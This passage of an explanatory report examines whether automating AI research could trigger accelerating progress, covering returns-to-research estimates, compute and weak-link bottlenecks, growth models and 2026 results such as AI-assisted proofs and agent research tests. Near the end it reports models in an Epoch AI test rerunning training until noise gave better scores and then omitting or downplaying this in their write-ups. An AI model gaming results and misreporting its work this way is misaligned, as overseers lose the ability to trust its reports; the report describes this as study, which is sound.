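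They explain the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, which is equivalent to returns to research above 1.

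Eth and Davidson estimated the real returns by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, relying mainly on studies by Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean if AI did all the research on fixed hardware and there was no duplication penalty.

| Type of software | Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
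|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

These figures are very uncertain. The plausible range for image recognition, the most relevant figure, is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because studies of efficiency miss many improvements in what AI can do. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power had also grown rapidly, and researchers may have needed the extra power to find better algorithms. They thought acceleration on fixed hardware was "at least decently likely". In a companion note, Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50%.

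Even a loop that fades could produce rapid progress for a while. If returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Chan and colleagues use more optimistic estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

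The estimate for image recognition and the ones Chan and colleagues use come from studies of the computing needed to train a model, but how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to use the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives most weight to the computing needed for use. On these figures, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07.

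Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must keep taking over new kinds of research task as well as getting cheaper, because many copies of a weak researcher may never equal a brilliant one. Since 2023, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 131 days, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work still left to people. That pace is probably fast enough to meet the condition, though the estimate assumes that METR's 96 timed tasks resemble AI research as a whole.

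Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. The input that mattered most was how fast AI becomes more efficient. Lasting acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach the loop through what companies could measure today, before AI research is fully automated. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three terms:

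- **Returns to research.** Algorithms had been becoming about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set the returns at 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capabilities.** They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
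- **The effect of capabilities on research.** This is the extra research a company gets done when its AI gains one point. Nobody has measured it directly.

They therefore calculated how large the missing term would have to be for progress to continue without more staff or computing power. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If one extra point raises research productivity by about 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% better, which adds roughly one more point, and progress can continue. If the gain is larger, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates.

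For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Anthropic's best model of that time, so a fourfold gain since then works out at about 9% per point. By their formula, a one-point improvement would lead to a further 0.56 points, then 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. The loop would more than double the effect of any outside improvement, but it would not sustain itself unless staff had become roughly ten times as productive.

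The survey is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff are only one of the things research needs. If research effort only doubled, the gain per point was about 4%. Estimates of how staff productivity affects overall progress differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implies they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast.

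The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how much more efficient algorithms become each year range from about 2.5-fold for training the largest models to tenfold when all improvements are counted. Using tenfold in the formula would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But research effort may have more than tripled each year, which would raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistants.

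The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop has not yet become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. If so, the latest figure would be higher than 9%, which is an average since early 2025.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or machine, test many of their ideas by training models. If each idea needs a large experiment, millions of extra researchers would soon be waiting for the same computers.

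Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to staff. Each 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. The companies easily substituted computing for staff, which suggests that extra thinking could also make up for scarce computing.

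They then repeated the analysis counting experiments close in size to the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the result reversed. Extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments at all. In that case, AI research on fixed hardware would accelerate only if β were below zero, which would mean that even a fixed team of people would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

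The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. They based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their results could still hold if the true ratio was constant at some other value, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second analysis.

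How much automation could speed up AI research depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, and that small experiments can reveal a lot. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so experiments on models that size still take as much computing as before. Some improvements are also hard to spot in small experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of computing but relatively small ones at low levels.

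Limited computing power could stop the acceleration even if it doesn't set an absolute limit on research output. In Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing accounts for two-thirds of research output, so doubling the number of researchers on the same hardware raises output by only about 26%. This cuts the returns to research roughly threefold, to below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration.

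### Growth spurts

Thinking might also replace computing easily at first and less easily later. In a forum discussion, Whitfill accepted that this could produce a burst of acceleration that later fades. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and think AI is likely to cause them because it will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient cuts the total computing needed by 25%, and making it ten times as efficient cuts it by 45%. No improvement to that process can cut the total by more than half, so overall efficiency can at most double, which would add about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

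A process can also reach a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. A company could therefore pass the 15% threshold one year and fall below it the next.

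Without such a bottleneck, software could improve much further. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could rise by a factor of a million to 10 million billion after full automation. They equate this to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Those years of AI progress might not bring equal progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities need to improve for the loop to accelerate. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if better algorithms kept improving them at the same rate, but they could lag if further gains required data that algorithms cannot supply.

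An AI system that changes a training program can run it, see whether it works and learn from the result. In biology, feedback is slower, more expensive and less clear. AI may therefore improve fastest in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up came too early for automated research to be a likely cause. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more training by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, all mainly about programming or mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside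 tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

Effects on the wider economy have been much smaller. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Slow adoption may explain part of this, so the small effects do not prove that AI lacks broad capabilities.

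Narrow progress in AI research could still lead to progress in other fields. An AI system trying to improve its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be most valuable in fields where data are scarce.

### Routes to medicine, energy and manufacturing

AI could speed up other fields most directly by doing research in them. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a hundredfold increase in research effort in those fields would eventually produce about 75 years' worth of progress at 2% a year, but only as a one-time speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that computational chemistry could produce new materials while messier fields remained slow. New materials might improve batteries or solar cells, but firms would still have to manufacture and install them. Likewise, AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to make, distribute and administer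 it.

Better AI could also speed up AI research by bringing in revenue, which pays for more computers and data. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still supply most of their budgets. Local opposition also hinders physical expansion, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Chips and robots have the greatest potential to spread the acceleration to the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that returns to chip research have recently been about 5. They reduce this to 3 to count only the contribution of human thinking, double that to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lower it to 4 because easy improvements are running out. They think AI that designs chips has about a 65% chance of producing acceleration on its own. The chance is about 80% for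 chip production, where robots would build the factories, and about 90% for software, chip design and chip production together. These rough judgements leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

Robots that could build and run chip factories could probably also build power stations and other factories. Progress would then spread well beyond computing through the economic loop. But the production loop would probably start later than the software loop. A software company can update its models in weeks, but robots able to do all this work would first have to be designed, built and supplied with materials.

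## Which slow steps could hold progress back?

Chip factories take years to build and clinical trials take years to run, and better software does not remove either wait. Both are possible weak links, tasks whose slowness limits everything else. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Better engines would not have saved it. The dispute over automated research is largely about how many such tasks the research depends on and how soon machines could do them.

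### Half the tasks, twice the progress

Benjamin Jones built his 2025 model of research around three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how much more machines get done per dollar than people, and how badly a shortfall in one task holds back the rest.

In the strictest case, extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. With a fixed budget, unlimited machine skill at half the tasks would then at most double the rate of progress, and unlimited skill at 90% of them would raise it at most tenfold. These limits are the same as with a fixed number of researchers.

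Researchers can usually make up for part of a shortage. The table shows the results of Jones's equation for the strict case and for the looser case he considers typical. Each figure is a multiple of the rate of progress that humans alone would achieve on the same budget.

| Share of tasks machines do | Strict case, machines 10 times as productive per dollar | Strict case, unlimited skill | Typical field, 10 times as productive | Typical field, unlimited skill |
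|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 9.6 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit | 10 | no limit |

In both cases, machines with a tenfold advantage at 90% of the tasks do more for progress than machines that are perfect at half of them. Loosening the bottlenecks helps a great deal only when the machines are extremely good. The figures cover only the first effect of automation, before discoveries get harder and progress slows again.

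### How tight are the bottlenecks?

In a 2019 study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them. The study is indirect evidence about AI because it compared people working in teams, not people working with machines.

Jones also points to tasks at which machines already far surpass people. A matrix calculation that his computer finishes in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not learned how the economy works thousands of times faster. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize, but Jones thinks it has not by itself sped up drug design much. A huge improvement at one task can therefore have a small effect overall, though these cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if machines improved at most tasks at once.

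About a third of R&D spending today goes on equipment, materials and buildings rather than people. Starting from that share, Jones calculated what it would take to make progress ten times as fast in a typical field. AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however intelligent it was. If it took over 60% of them, machines would also have to become 100 times as productive as they are now, but that falls to ten times if it took over 80%.

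### A drug and a proof

To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a harmful mutation, work out how the protein involved behaves, and find a compound that disrupts it without doing too much damage elsewhere. Then they test the compound in cells, in animals and in people. Machines could take over most of the thinking, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the drug affects patients. If design took four years and testing eight, instant design would cut the total from 12 years to eight.

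A mathematical proof involves no such wait, since a computer can check each step as soon as someone writes it in a suitable form. So Jones expects superintelligent machines to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

The eight-year trials in the drug example delay new treatments, but they don't limit how many arrive each year. If machines designed ten times as many good drugs and hospitals ran ten times as many trials, ten times as many drugs would arrive every year after the first eight years. Patients, doctors and money would set the limit. Machines could also design drugs that are more likely to succeed. If the success rate rose from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Long trials slow progress most when each design depends on the result of the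 last one, because a century has room for only 12 rounds of eight years.

Even in mathematics, some tasks still need people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Charles Jones remarks, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Machines might learn to choose good questions and remove this weak link, but greater skill can't shorten the wait when a clinical trial has to follow patients for five years after treatment.

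### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed such limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested asking how much being cleverer helps with a given task, and how soon, and called the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He listed five factors that can keep those returns low:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build.
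- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few experimental results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws forbid some experiments, and people are slow to change their habits or may refuse to.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

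Amodei nevertheless forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He expected these factors, of which only the physical laws are absolute, to limit AI severely at first. Later, he expected AI to find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that need fewer experiments.

Benjamin Jones used the model to test Amodei's picture of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He found that in a typical field, millions of such geniuses would speed up progress less than tenfold if they could do less than half of the research tasks from inside a computer. Amodei forecasts a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology. If the model is right, that depends on automating a good deal of laboratory work as well as thought.

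Human constraints are probably the hardest of Amodei's factors to forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Charles Jones notes that driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the American military's research agency more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

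Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They also use drug trials as an example, but object to ending the discussion once a slow step has been identified. They want to know whether that step could be faster, including what prevents simulations from replacing some tests and how regulators might work differently.

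Redesigning how medicines are developed can remove some of the delay, but how much depends on the disease. In 2020, companies developed covid vaccines in less than a year, partly because they overlapped stages of testing usually done one after another, and because governments paid for production before the results were known. However, those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a dementia drug has to wait for the dementia to progress, unless researchers find an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome.

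### What seventy years of automation suggest

Weak links also exist outside research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how weak links affect the whole American economy. They assumed that every kind of output needs a fixed set of tasks, that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and that more of one task is a poor substitute for another.

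They then needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. No such record existed, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each date. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

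From these figures and official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. The benefit of automation comes from that difference. A firm gains almost nothing when it first gives a task to a machine, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, but it gains afterwards as the machine keeps improving.

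In a counterfactual where machines kept improving after 1950 but firms never used them for any new task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, while people's slow improvement would have held back the rest.

The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Assuming tighter bottlenecks lowers it to 57%, and assuming looser ones raises it to 134%, which would mean productivity would have fallen without new automation. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (February 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of past growth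 at "around half".

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future with their model. They added the feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, and set β at 3, close to the usual estimate for the American economy.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the long run, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, but falls to about 0.5% a year if people must always do 3% of them. These two paths are practically identical for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from recent statistics which one the economy is on.

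In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, output becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The feedback loop is about twice as strong as such an explosion requires, but the model still takes about 40 years to reach it because everything else depends on a shrinking group of tasks that people still do.

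Jones and Tonetti have since revised these figures upwards. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a version in which growth in the computer-industry case reaches 13% by 2040. Jones had already shown that figure in a talk in May, along with slightly faster growth in the historical case. The gap between the two cases matters more than the revision, and it comes almost entirely from differences in how fast machines improve.

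A simpler calculation shows why bottlenecks have such a large effect in the model. Suppose machines became infinitely good at all the mental work that now earns a third of national income, and nothing else changed. If bottlenecks were as strong as Jones and Tonetti prefer to assume, output would rise by less than a fifth. With weaker bottlenecks it would rise by half, and with even weaker ones it would more than triple. The calculation ignores any new ideas the machines would produce, which is a large omission because research is part of that mental work.

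### From faster research to a richer economy

Weak links can slow research within a field, and the slowest fields can then hold back the whole economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". In health, for example, curing heart disease would add fewer years to people's lives than one might expect, because many of the patients saved would later develop cancer or dementia.

Spending has a similar effect on growth statistics, which weight each kind of output by how much people spend on it. When machines make something cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less to measured growth. For example, computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% in the most recent data, although firms were using far more computing power.

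In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) rely partly on this argument. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and accept that standard growth theory allows output to explode. But they consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

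In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Firms automate quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things machines make, and not on personal services or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

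A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. But they are related, because machines able to do all research could probably also help firms automate quickly. Even so, the list shows why a breakthrough in research would not be enough.

Growth of 4–5% a year would itself be a large change. At 4.7%, Americans would be twice as rich in 15 years, whereas at 2% they would be about a third richer. If better technology caused the increase, the rate of progress would have more than doubled. This could be a one-time speed-up or the start of an acceleration, and Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what happens in the second half of the century. Benjamin Jones also warns against treating tenfold acceleration as the only worthwhile result. He calculates that raising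 productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years as they are now.

### How fast could machines take over the rest?

In these models, growth depends on how quickly automation happens as well as how strong the bottlenecks are. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited machine skill at tasks accounting for 95% of income would raise output about 3.6-fold if nothing else changed. That is growth of 2.6% a year if spread over 50 years, or nearly 14% a year over ten. Either way, the growth ends once that gain is complete, because people still do the tasks that account for the other 5%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise concludes that automation within a decade could cause a surge in growth despite substantial bottlenecks, though it calls the strength of this argument unclear.

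For acceleration to last longer, machines must keep taking over new tasks faster than the remaining ones become obstacles, which is the race that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues described. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth becomes very rapid well before AI does every task. It may exceed 20% a year when AI does just 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI does between half and 70%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of the tasks in American business, yet growth is still about 2%. The two papers' task shares aren't directly comparable, because Jones and Tonetti include tasks that tractors and typewriters took over long ago. But the contrast shows how much a model's results depend on what it counts as a task and how easily one task can replace another.

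Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to timing. In this view, AI became general enough to carry skills from one task to another about a decade ago, which is too recent to show up in data that mostly end between 2017 and 2023. Robots able to do general human work would arrive around 2030. Any weak links after that, such as a shortage of energy, would mostly not involve human labour.

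For the human share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2026 to 1% in 2040, as forecast, machines would have to take over about 19% of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly 11 times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those are computer tasks, so applying the trend to physical work is an extrapolation.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives more general reasons for doubting that past automation is a good guide. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research advancing faster than everything else, which the software loop requires. AI might also reduce duplicated work or make old discoveries easier to build on, which would change the values of λ and β that Jones and Tonetti took from human research.

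Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas inventors have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Charles Jones's own account supports this, since he says weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But inventors had the same incentive to work on bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, and the tasks people still do are the ones those efforts did not automate.

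Coey also proposes counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow as fast as firms buy computers. This would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, however, a task done by a digital worker is an automated task, so growth would still depend on how many tasks such workers could do, and how soon. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them.

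### The last 1%

Karnofsky's version of the argument is especially vulnerable to weak links because his definition of PASTA includes the word "everything". In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names full automation as the weakest point of his series. If AI did 99% of what science and technology need, the last 1% might slow progress so much that the effect would be far smaller than he had predicted. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulators' approval. Even systems that could do everything might have to wait for results.

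He added that this affects the forecasts he relied on. When experts estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, they may be picturing slightly less capable machines, such as ones with human intellectual ability that people don't instinctively trust. He argued that such a small difference could have very large consequences.

Karnofsky replied that only a few activities, which together sustain a feedback loop, need to be fully automated, not the whole economy. He suggested developing better computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and probes that could build more computers in space. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. None of these would slow the production of solar panels, but rewiring an old building,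 which is also on their list, is closer to the kind of work that might.

This reply reduces the requirement but does not meet it. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not shown how each necessary activity could run without waiting for people or experiments. A loop of mines, factories and power stations would still need robots good enough to maintain all of it and, at least on Earth, land and permits. Much of what people mean by progress could also lag behind, since energy and computing power might double every year while a new cancer drug still spent most of a decade in trials.

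## What have automated researchers achieved so far?

How much weak links matter depends on which research tasks machines can already do, and by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about that. A solved problem is evidence of what machines can do, and a survey of scientists can show how much time AI saves them, but neither measures how fast technology improves. Productivity statistics come closest, but they are the slowest to show a change.

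### Proofs that a computer can check

The most impressive results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

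*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement on who did what. He chose to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him and astonished him dozens of times. His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends less than six weeks later with a more general version of the hypothesis. A week before the release, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

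Checking the proof took about a day. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Two programs had confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the reasoning. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran his own checks with Claude's help and reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of these checkers checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

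Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In his own statement, Alpöge predicted that the argument would become far simpler, probably very soon.

A month earlier, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. The hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n.

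Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model, and people may have contributed less to it than to the Riemann proof. The website that hosts the paper lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many combinations satisfy the conditions.

The refutation of ETH removes the support for many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't make any existing program faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has little immediate practical effect, since mathematicians had already worked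 out many of the hypothesis's consequences by assuming it was true. Both results are major discoveries, but so far neither has added much to progress in the sense of better methods for producing things people want.

They are better evidence of ability. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the Riemann proof counters the suspicion that AI was only solving easy problems that nobody had got round to, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of dangerously advanced AI. A sceptic could voice that suspicion before the autumn of 2026. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making a similar point about a collection of open problems. AI had helped to solve about fifty, mostly the easiest, and about six hundred remained.

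### Open-ended AI research

Some AI research is also easy for a computer to check, and AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) already do well at it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model. Choosing a hypothesis, or deciding to abandon an approach and start again, is much harder to score automatically.

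Two tests in 2026 covered these harder parts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The standard to match was a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

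Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for the questions they had studied, and gave these to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. They were asked to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

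| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Invent a training method | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invent a training method | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, but it already knew the human method | Highest score, but below the human method |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, but it already knew the human method | Tried the human method, then abandoned it |
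| Claude Opus 4.8 | Write a paper on AI personas | Rejected, with a score of 2 out of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Write a paper on TabPFN, an AI model for data in tables | Rejected, with a score of 1 out of 6 |

The agents in the second test did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they rejected their best ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

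In Epoch AI's test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 exaggerated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People therefore had to check every result, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save. The newer models' results are also discouraging because they suggest that models have difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

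Both tests are small and set a high standard. Epoch AI compared the models with a single human success, although many human attempts to improve training presumably achieve less. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Weaknesses in the software that ran the agents might also explain some of the failures. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in almost all the same ways.

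More capable models have appeared since, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the newest, on tasks that Epoch AI's staff had needed to do, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

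People disagree about how much these failures matter. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study with Kirgis, discuss it in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect rapid progress on goals that a computer can score, such as making AI systems cheaper to run, but don't think this will lead to explosive progress. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research people can turn into tests with reliable scores.

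### Productivity in AI companies

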